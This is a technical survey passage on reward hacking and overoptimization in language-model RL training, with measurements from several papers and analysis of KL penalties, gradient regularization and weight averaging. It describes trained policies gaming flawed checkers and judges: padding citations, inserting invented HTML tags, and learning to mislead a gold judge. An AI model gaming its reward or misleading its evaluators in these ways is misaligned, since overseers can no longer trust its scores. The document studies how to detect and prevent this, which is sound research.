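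A developer could choose the averaging coefficients by checking accuracy on held-out questions, but the same check would have shown that the step-500 agent was better than the step-1,000 one, without training any specialists. Averaging also wouldn't have corrected the flaw in the reward, because good grounding and few searches are only worth having when the answer is right. The gate builds that condition into training, but the condition is missing from Verma's five-term sum and from five specialists trained on its separate terms.

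## Why does a rising training reward stop meaning better behaviour in deployment?

Verma's agent earned more and more training reward while getting fewer held-out questions right. To find where such a gap comes from, a developer would need four averages: the proxy reward on training prompts, the proxy reward on new prompts from the same source, the true reward on those new prompts, and the true reward in real use. Call them $P_{\text{train}}$, $P_{\text{new}}$, $T_{\text{new}}$ and $T_{\text{use}}$. Then

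$$P_{\text{train}} - T_{\text{use}} = (P_{\text{train}} - P_{\text{new}}) + (P_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{new}}) + (T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{use}}).$$

In an invented example, the four averages are 0.90, 0.86, 0.70 and 0.65:

| Difference | Size (invented) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt gap, $P_{\text{train}} - P_{\text{new}}$ | 0.04 | The policy fits its training prompts too closely |
| Proxy gap, $P_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{new}}$ | 0.16 | The reward is wrong about the policy's responses |
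| Deployment gap, $T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{use}}$ | 0.05 | Real use differs from the test |

The training score is 0.25 too high, mostly because of the proxy gap. Only the prompt gap is the generalization gap that researchers study in supervised learning. A developer who tested this policy's *proxy* reward on new prompts would see it drop by only 0.04 and might think training had gone well.

Any of the three gaps can be negative. To subtract the rewards, we also need them on the same scale, which takes some work with reward models because their zero point is arbitrary.

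### A task with an exact true reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a task where a computer can calculate the true reward. A small program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model being trained has to explain each decision by citing the features behind it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a computer can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The true reward is mainly an F1 score for the cited features.

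One of the proxies checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so citing every feature always passed. If three features matter and the model cites eight, including those three, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1. The F1 score is then 0.55, but the proxy score is still the maximum.

After 150 training steps on this proxy, a model with 4 billion parameters had a proxy reward of 1.000 in training and 0.940 on unseen rule sets. Its true reward on the unseen sets fell from 0.731 before training to 0.667. The prompt gap, between proxy reward in training and on unseen sets, was 0.06. The proxy gap, between proxy and true reward on unseen sets, was 0.273. Two runs trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905, so the model could learn the task, and the proxy caused the decline.

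A large proxy gap doesn't always do harm, though. Another proxy used an outdated copy of the rules with one rule missing, and scored explanations 0.3 to 0.4 too low. Models trained on it did about as well as those trained on the exact reward, because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and ranking is most of what GRPO-style training uses. Misranking caused the damage, and the same amount of it did more than twice as much damage when the proxy overestimated quality as when it underestimated it. This is because training reinforces bad behaviour that the proxy overestimates, whereas underestimating mostly wastes good answers.

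The size of the damage is much less certain than its direction. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, training on the flawed proxy always ended with a lower true reward than training on the exact one. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

### How far optimization can go before true reward falls

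Gao and colleagues made the founding measurement of overoptimization in a 2022 simulation. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people, and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then tracked the policy's gold score as optimization moved the policy away from its starting point, and measured the distance as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence.

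The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall.

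Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$N$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

As an example with made-up numbers, let $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$N$. The gold score peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, where the gain is 1.0. Reaching that peak takes about 150 samples per prompt. With 22,000 samples, the divergence is 9 and the gain drops to 0.75, so the extra computation makes the answers worse.

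Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with proxy size, and the exponential makes the peak very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

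A larger policy didn't overoptimize sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

However, the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much farther in KL than best-of-$N$ did, both to reach its peak gold score and to go past that point. The two methods looked far more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead.

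The coefficients came from GPT-3 models and are out of date, but the shape of the curves has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods like DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

The gold model is only a stand-in for human preferences, so the experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model but misses the gold model's own errors about what people prefer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

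### Selection favours overestimated responses

The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies this "winner's curse" to best-of-$N$ sampling. The response with the highest proxy score is likely to be good, but the proxy is also likely to have scored it too high.

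Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, where quality and noise each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of any proxy score is noise. If we pick the response with the highest proxy score out of 16, its proxy score averages about 2.5 and its true quality about 1.25. If we pick from 1,000, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. The proxy now overestimates quality by about 2.3 instead of 1.25, but the chosen response is still better on average than the one picked from 16.

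Noise of this kind therefore makes the training score misleading but never makes more optimization harmful. Gao and colleagues make the same point about their own curves, arguing that because the gold score fell, something besides this noise must also have gone wrong.

One possible reason is that the proxy reward is wrong only at its highest scores. Khalaf and colleagues collected 60,000 responses to one prompt and altered the scores so that, above a cutoff, a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. If the cutoff is the top 5%, a single sample lands in the faulty region one time in 20. Best-of-$N$ picks the highest-scoring sample, so it returns a faulty response whenever at least one of the $N$ samples lands there. The chance of that is $1 - 0.95^N$, which is 51% for $N = 14$ and 92% for $N = 50$. A flaw that rarely shows up in ordinary sampling can therefore affect most outputs after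 selection.

They also prove that, for best-of-$N$ and similar methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction as optimization gets stronger or has exactly one turning point, so there is at most one peak to look for. They call this theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, which is a bit strong, since it allows the true reward to keep rising forever.

Finding that peak requires some true scores. HedgeTune takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores and solves for the best $N$, or for a softer rule that picks high-scoring responses more often without always taking the top one. The tests used small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, some of them on preference data with a quarter of the labels wrong. In the runs where true reward rose and then fell, tuning kept the policy near the peak. When optimizing a proxy lowered true reward from the start,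 the best setting was not to use the proxy at all.

Best-of-$N$ sampling has no training prompts for the policy to overfit, so its reward hacking comes entirely from the proxy gap.

### The policy leaves the reward model's data behind

Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mostly because the policy's responses drifted away from those the reward model was trained on. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may score a ten-page answer higher still, even though no labeller ever compared answers that long. Optimization then makes such answers common.

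Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for this drift by comparing a reward model's internal representations of responses from before and after reinforcement learning, across four language models and 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking were consistently outliers from the original distribution, while normal responses from the same trained policies stayed close to it. This result fits the explanation, but it comes from a specially designed reward model and relies on GPT-4 to identify the hacking.

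To learn to exploit a flaw, a policy also has to find it often enough during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies on mathematics with a model judge as the only reward. It measured hacking as the increase, from before training, in the share of answers that were wrong but accepted by the judge, so the judge's initial mistakes didn't count. One judge was built to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. Training exploited this flaw after about 300 accepted samples. But a policy that the experimenters hadn't primed for it produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts, and never learned to exploit it.

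The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the responses the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, every stage gains $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total is

$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage and that distances are additive, neither of which was tested.

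### A KL penalty limits movement but leaves the errors in place

The usual defence is the KL penalty. Call its strength $c$, to keep it apart from the $\beta$ in the curves above. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a known formula:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/c}.$$

If the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, the exponential splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that the effect of an error grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

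If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and one is really better by 1 point, the optimal policy gives the better one $e^{1/c}$ times as often as the other, which is about 2.7 times for $c = 1$ and 22,000 times for $c = 0.1$. The ratio is the same if the responses are equally good but the proxy overestimates one of them by 1 point. A stronger penalty weakens the effects of the error and the real improvement by the same factor, so it can't separate them.

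The penalty helps when the reward model's worst errors are on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. This is often true because the reward model's training data tend to come from a similar policy. But the penalty treats new responses the same way whether they are better or worse.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given distance, the penalized runs even had higher proxy scores with no gain in gold score, which means a wider proxy gap. They warn that this could depend heavily on the training settings. (Real training also falls short of the formula. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and DPO all earned much less reward than the optimum allows for the same KL divergence, whereas best-of-$N$ came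 close to it.)

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for some policies and too strict for others, so they changed the reward instead. After ordinary training, they fine-tuned the reward model to give low scores to the responses that best-of-$N$ sampling would pick with it, while still predicting the human preferences in the data. On a set of Reddit posts, best-of-$N$ summaries then beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. PPO without any KL penalty also did well on the new reward, even though the resulting policy was far from the data. A large KL divergence is therefore not in itself a sign of reward hacking.

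### Automatic checkers and model judges

Much recent training replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer or a language model that judges it, and both can accept wrong answers.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Acceptance on training prompts can't exceed 100%, so the prompt gap was at most 0.6 points, while the proxy gap was 97.2 points. The setup made hacking easy, because 30% of the initial fine-tuning examples showed wrong answers that the checker would accept.

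The starting mix also mattered in their simpler simulations. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, training made correct answers more common. At 30%, correct answers first became more common and then rarer, and at 50% they became rarer throughout training.

Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method can do with the checker's verdicts alone. If the correct and incorrect answers among the accepted ones swapped places, the checker would give the same verdicts, and a complete log of training, including every response, verdict and weight, would be identical. A correction that made wrong answers rarer in the original case would make right answers rarer in the swapped one. So no method that uses only the log, including a KL penalty or any other regularizer, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. This is a worst-case result, and a penalty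 may still help in practice when the wrong answers are the unusual ones. Checking a quarter of the accepted answers against the truth, and training against the errors, raised correctness in the digit task to 95.2%.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger version of the gold-model experiment with model judges. The gold judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the training judges were models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters trained on its scores. When the training judges gave a score directly, most policies eventually got the maximum score from them on held-out prompts, while the scores from the gold judge fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

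When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores rose too, and the proxy gap appeared to have almost closed. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one policy trained this way, they found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge instead of doing what users asked. The same policy won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark that used a different judge.

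Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers also doesn't show how well it will work when a model is trained against it. On such a set, the largest direct judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the smallest of these reasoning judges did (87.8 against 85.9 on a standard agreement scale), yet training against the two had very different results.

Some hacks are ordinary. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), policies trained against judges on school-level mathematics gave wrong solutions that the judges accepted.

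Even a judge that makes few mistakes can apply the wrong standard. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics that list criteria specific to each question. They checked the training judge against three frontier models. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

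But the rubrics themselves were incomplete. The three frontier models favoured the strong-judge policy over the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the medical rubrics, but favoured the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers without a rubric. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and little of it penalized errors or padding. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. A better judge can't fix this part of the proxy gap, because it comes from the rubrics.

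### Which gaps could flatness or averaging change?

Averaging policies, or training towards a flat region, could plausibly shrink the prompt gap, much as SWA improved test accuracy on images, but the gap was already small in these experiments. It was 0.06 out of a combined 0.33 for Arunkumar and colleagues' padded explanations and less than a point in the digit task. Liu and colleagues' policies scored at or near the maximum on prompts not used in training.

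Weight averaging may help more with the deployment gap, at least when the gap comes from unfamiliar prompts, since Wortsman and colleagues' plain average did best on unusual images. This gap is also the hardest to interpret, because a good score can hide bad behaviour. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding model on real access-control policies, it still cited nearly every feature. Yet it had the highest F1 score of all the models, 0.779, because indiscriminate citing happened to suit that test.

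The training-log argument about the proxy gap also applies to averaging. The log includes the weights, so if swapping which accepted answers are right and which are wrong leaves the log unchanged, it leaves the average unchanged too. Averaging policies therefore can't separate the reward's errors from its correct judgements. It could still reduce the errors' effect indirectly, for example by leaving the policy closer to its starting point, as early stopping does. If separately trained policies exploit different errors, averaging could also weaken the effect of each.

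Flatness has the same limitation. If small weight changes barely affect the proxy reward, the nearby policies may all be good or may all exploit the same mistake. Averaging *reward models*, by contrast, changes the proxy itself and can cancel errors that the models don't share.

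## Do flatter solutions exploit their reward less?

Suppose a judge model gives a wrong answer a high score because of some odd formatting, but gives a nearly identical answer a low score. This exploit sits on a narrow peak of the proxy reward, so a training method that avoids narrow peaks should also avoid the exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that much reward hacking is of this kind.

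### Penalizing the slope

Ideally, they would maximize the proxy reward minus the reward model's error on the policy's current responses. Measuring that error takes new preference comparisons at every step, so they penalize the squared length of the gradient instead:

$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2.$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the average proxy reward of the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is called gradient regularization.

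If a policy has one weight and $J$ has a spike that rises by 1 over a distance of 0.1, the slope is about 10. With $\gamma = 0.02$, the penalty on the way up is about 2, twice the spike's height. A broad hill that rises by 1 over a distance of 1 has a penalty of only 0.02. At the top of both, the slope and the penalty are zero. The spike therefore keeps its full height in the penalized objective, but training has to cross a deep dip to reach it.

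The exact gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Ackermann and colleagues approximate it with two ordinary gradients:

1. Sample responses and compute the gradient $g_1$ of the loss, which is $-J$.
2. Move the weights slightly uphill in loss, to $\theta + \varepsilon g_1$, and compute the gradient $g_2$ there on the same responses.
3. Go back to $\theta$ and step against $g_1 + \gamma(g_2 - g_1)/\varepsilon$.

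For the one-weight loss $hx^2/2$, the added term is $\gamma h^2 x$ (this $\gamma$ absorbs a factor of 2). At the same distance from the minimum, ten times the curvature therefore makes the term a hundred times as large. In the mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001. With these values, $g_1$ cancels in the paper's pseudocode and the step uses only $g_2$. This is the SAM step, except that SAM always moves a fixed distance before computing the second gradient.

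The second gradient costs little in practice. It lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while sampling the responses took 7.4 seconds.

### From flat weights to an accurate reward

The theoretical argument treats a response as a point in a continuous space. The policy's weights determine an average response, and the policy adds normally distributed noise to it.

The first step goes from weights to responses. Changing the weights slightly shifts the average response slightly. If no small change in the weights costs much reward, then no small shift in the response does either. This extends a result that Lee and Yoon (2025) proved in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. (Both papers give only an upper limit on how large a shift is safe. The guaranteed size depends on the direction in which the weights move the response least.)

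The second step concerns sharp pairs, meaning two responses that are within a distance $\delta$ of each other but whose proxy scores differ by more than $K$. If the proxy reward is nearly level around the average response and its slope changes only gradually, sharp pairs are rare, because at least one of the two responses must be far from the average.

The third step assumes that the true reward is smooth, changing by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Two responses within $\delta$ of each other then differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If $K$ is larger than that, the proxy has exaggerated the difference in every sharp pair. Ackermann and colleagues show that

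$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P_{\text{sharp}},$$

where $P_{\text{sharp}}$ is the share of sharp pairs among the policy's responses. The excess loss measures how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would, using the Bradley-Terry loss that trains reward models.

For example, let $K = 3$ and $L\delta = 0.5$. In a sharp pair, the proxy assigns a probability of at least 95% to a person preferring one of the responses, while the true reward assigns at most 62% to the same preference. If a tenth of the pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.022. This guaranteed error is small compared with the total loss of 0.69 from predicting 50% for every pair.

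Many sharp pairs guarantee that the proxy is inaccurate, but a proxy with none can still be inaccurate, because the bound only sets a minimum on its error.

Language models don't fit these assumptions exactly. They choose from a discrete set of tokens, so there is no average response to shift slightly, and no agreed distance between two texts. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps using the model's internal representations. Mathematics is still harder to fit, because "the answer is 12" and "the answer is 13" are close by most measures but only one is correct, so even a perfect checker would produce sharp pairs. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

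### Does the gradient track the reward model's accuracy?

Ackermann and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. As in Gao and colleagues' simulation, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for people. They estimated sharpness as the largest drop in proxy reward across 32 random perturbations of the policy's weights. They also measured the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses, using the gold model's labels.

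In each of the run's several stages, the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) jumped at first while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and the proxy's loss all fell. This fits the theory, but it is a single run with no correlation coefficient, and anything that stabilizes during a stage would show the same pattern.

An experiment that varied the strength of the gradient penalty is more persuasive. On the same task, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters ended with a lower proxy loss when the penalty was stronger. With a strong penalty, the loss even fell below its starting value, which Ackermann and colleagues didn't see with a KL penalty. But they measured the total loss, which can also fall because the policy's responses have become easier to tell apart.

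### Resetting the reference policy

The stages in the Pythia run came from reference resets. This method periodically makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, here every 200 steps, instead of keeping the starting policy as the reference throughout training.

In theory, this only weakens the penalty. With proxy reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $c$, each fully trained stage multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/c}$, so $k$ stages multiply them by $e^{kr/c}$, as would one stage with a penalty of strength $c/k$. Five stages at strength 0.3 should therefore match one long run at 0.06.

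In practice, the two runs reached similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Resets also beat GRPO on three of the four models. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary, in per cent:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with a fixed KL reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
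| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Ackermann and colleagues credit the gain to flatness. Ordinary gradient descent is known to drift towards regions with small gradients late in training, and resets give each stage time to do so. But each new reference also keeps the policy near the good region the previous stage found. They cite this effect to explain why gradually weakening the penalty without moving the reference helped less than resets. None of the experiments separates the two explanations.

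### Gradient regularization against the KL penalty

They then tested explicit gradient regularization with no KL penalty at all. The first task was AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preference data and judged the final responses. The others used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with either an exact answer checker or a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters as judge. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and accuracy for GSM8K, in per cent:

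| Task and size of policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, exact checker, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | not run | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, exact checker, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | not run | 75.7 |
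| GSM8K, model judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | not run | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, model judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | not run | 67.8 |

AlpacaFarm is the fairest comparison with the KL penalty because Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best KL strength at each model size, trying five strengths for the two smaller models and two for the largest. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 6.4 points. They also repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including training new reward models, and gradient regularization won each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model.

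The GSM8K experiments used the KL strength from the earlier experiments without tuning it. It may have been too strong, since with the exact checker, the smaller model did worse with the penalty than without it. So these results don't show how gradient regularization compares with a well-tuned KL penalty.

The judge experiment is the clearest case of reward hacking. The judge scored each response from 1 to 5, with access to the correct answer. Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to get high scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as true accuracy collapsed. Gradient regularization roughly doubled the final accuracy, to 41.0%, but the same model reached 56.2% with the exact checker, so the judge's mistakes still lowered accuracy a lot.

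With the exact checker, the problem was mostly an imbalance between formatting, which was worth up to 3 points, and correct answers, which were worth up to 2. Policies trained without a penalty concentrated on formatting, while those trained with gradient regularization did slightly worse on formatting but answered more questions correctly. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 57.6% with gradient regularization and to 54.8% without it. After step 250, the unpenalized policy's accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3%, while the regularized policy's rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues call the focus on easy questions a form of reward hacking, but it doesn't depend on any error in the reward, so it has more in common with the imbalances that cause problems in joint training.

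One result raises doubts about the theory. Strictly, the second gradient should use new responses sampled from the shifted weights. On the Reddit task with the smaller Pythia model, doing this scored at most 53.0%, while the shortcut of reusing the old responses scored 58.4%. Each figure comes from one run. If these figures are win rates like those in the resets table, both are below the 62.2% for GRPO with a KL penalty, though the runs may have differed in length.

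### When the flat region is wrong

Many rewards have errors that aren't sharp. For example, a proxy might give one point for every 100 words when readers like 200-word responses best. Two responses that differ by 10 words differ by only 0.1 in score, so the score doesn't change sharply at any length. But when two responses of different lengths are both over 200 words, the proxy gives the longer one a higher score, even though readers prefer the shorter one.

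Let the policy's single weight be its average length in words. The slope is 0.01 everywhere, so the gradient penalty is the same at every length, and the policy keeps getting longer as it would without the penalty.

The problem gets worse if the proxy levels off, as many scores do. Suppose the score is $1 - e^{-n/200}$ for $n$ words. Its slope is about 55 times smaller at 1,000 words than at 200, so the penalty is smaller for long responses, and gradient regularization pushes the policy towards them. A developer watching the gradient norm might take its fall as a good sign.

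Ackermann and colleagues write that gradient regularization could favour flat but incorrect regions and even cause reward hacking, and they concede that their theory doesn't rule this out. They didn't observe it, and they know of no proxy with such regions.

Flat solutions look like they could exploit some of the proxies from earlier experiments, including Arunkumar and colleagues' check on cited features and Moya and colleagues' two-digit checker. GRPO gets no signal when every response in a group earns the same reward, so a policy that has completely hacked a pass-or-fail checker is in a perfectly flat region. Neither experiment used gradient regularization, which might have kept the policies from reaching that region, but a small gradient at the end of training wouldn't have revealed the hacking.

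### Other ways of seeking flatness

Lee and Yoon tested SAM with PPO on simulated walking and running robots. SAM made the reward much flatter, reducing the largest curvature for a two-legged walker from 7,240 to 272. The policies also coped better with disturbed movements and with changes in body mass or friction.

They also added random noise to the reward during training, which reduced the walker's final score by 54% with ordinary PPO and by 17% with SAM. But the noise averages to zero whatever the policy does, so a policy can't exploit it. The experiment therefore shows that flat policies tolerate a noisy reward, not that they exploit a flawed one less.

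SAM has a different benefit for language models. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, applied it to GRPO on mathematics problems, with a flatness measure falling from 0.443 to 0.060 (lower is flatter). For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, single-attempt accuracy was 15.2%, against 15.6% for ordinary GRPO. But the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%. They explain this by showing that SAM can slow the growth of already common correct solutions relative to rare ones. Since their rewards came from checking answers automatically, the experiment says little about exploiting a faulty reward. (*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies SAM to DPO.)

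Image generation fits Ackermann and colleagues' assumptions better than text does, because an image can change slightly without changing in quality. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) fine-tuned an image generator on one model of human taste and scored the results with two others. They measured sharpness by how much a small change to the image could lower the training reward. As sharpness rose, the other two scores tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. These figures also come from one training run, so sharpness and the scores could each have changed as training went on without one affecting the other.

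Their remedy trains on the lowest reward found near each image, or near the current weights, instead of the reward at the exact image or weights. They report that each version reduced reward hacking and that combining the two worked best.

Evolution strategies favor flat regions without computing gradients. In each round, the method adds random noise to the weights many times, scores the resulting models, and moves the weights towards the models that scored well. It therefore raises the average reward of models near the current weights. At a peak with curvature $h$, noise of variance $s^2$ lowers that average by $hs^2/2$, so the method penalizes a sharp peak even at its top, where the gradient penalty vanishes.

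Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with evolution strategies and compared them with models trained by reinforcement learning. When they rewarded short answers, the models trained by reinforcement learning tended to hack the reward unless they added a penalty, while those trained with evolution strategies didn't. They think the reward is harder to hack when training optimizes a distribution of models rather than a single one. But the two methods differ in much more than flatness, including how they explore.

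A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubts the explanation. Whether a behaviour counts as hacking depends on what the designers wanted, which the reward function does not encode, so the commenter sees no general reason for hacks to be more sensitive to weight changes than intended solutions. The commenter suggests measuring the reward at weights near known hacks, which would test the explanation more directly than comparing final scores.

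### Perturbing the reward model instead

All these methods concern how the reward changes when the policy or its output changes. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the *reward model* would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage. That sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely, so an error in it pushes the policy the wrong way.

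They consider changes only to the reward model's last layer, which turns an internal representation $v_j$ of response $j$ into a score. The smallest change that can flip the sign of the advantage $A_j$ has size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|v_j - \bar v\|},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average representation in the group. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \tau/\Delta_j$, where $\tau$ is the size of error to guard against.

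With $\tau = 0.1$, a response with an advantage of 0.5 at a distance of 2 from the average has $\Delta = 0.25$ and keeps 60% of its advantage. An unusual response with the same advantage at a distance of 10 has $\Delta = 0.05$. Its multiplier is −1, so training discourages the response as strongly as it would otherwise have encouraged it.

On Reddit summaries with the smaller Pythia model, SignCert-PO won 60.0% of comparisons, while a variant of GRPO won 21.0%. On AlpacaFarm with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary training lowered the win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while SignCert-PO raised it to 48.6%. SignCert-PO didn't help a Qwen model of the same size on summaries, and it collapsed with a very weak KL penalty, as the baseline did.

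The large gain with Pythia may partly reflect a weak baseline. Ono and colleagues used a KL strength of 0.01, while Ackermann and colleagues searched between 0.03 and 0.08 and got 62.2% from GRPO in a similar setup. The main comparison doesn't include gradient regularization. SignCert-PO also has a similar flat-but-wrong problem. If the reward model scores long answers much higher, a small change to its last layer won't flip the sign, so the method treats the mistake as reliable.

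### Are averaged policies flat?

Penalizing sharpness is still direct optimization, but with a changed objective that affects every training step. Averaging combines policies after training, without optimizing for a flat reward. In supervised learning, averaged networks were often but not always flatter.

None of the reward experiments here measured the flatness of an averaged policy. Ackermann and colleagues mention Elastic Reset, a 2023 method that periodically replaces the policy with a running average of its weights, but don't measure its sharpness. Their 32-perturbation test would work on both an averaged policy and the policies that went into it. Even a flatter average would need a check against the true reward, because a policy can be very flat and still write far too much.

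## Does averaging policies limit overoptimization?

If averaging several policies increases true reward, it may be because averaging cancels flaws that differ between runs, or only because it keeps the policy closer to the starting point. Early stopping would do the latter with less compute. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) reports the most detailed experiments, in which weights are merged at three separate points in RLHF.

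### The three stages of WARP

WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) starts from a model already trained on example answers, then uses REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, to train it against a reward model.

The first stage changes only the KL penalty. The penalty normally compares the policy with the starting model, but WARP compares it with an exponential moving average of the policy's own weights:

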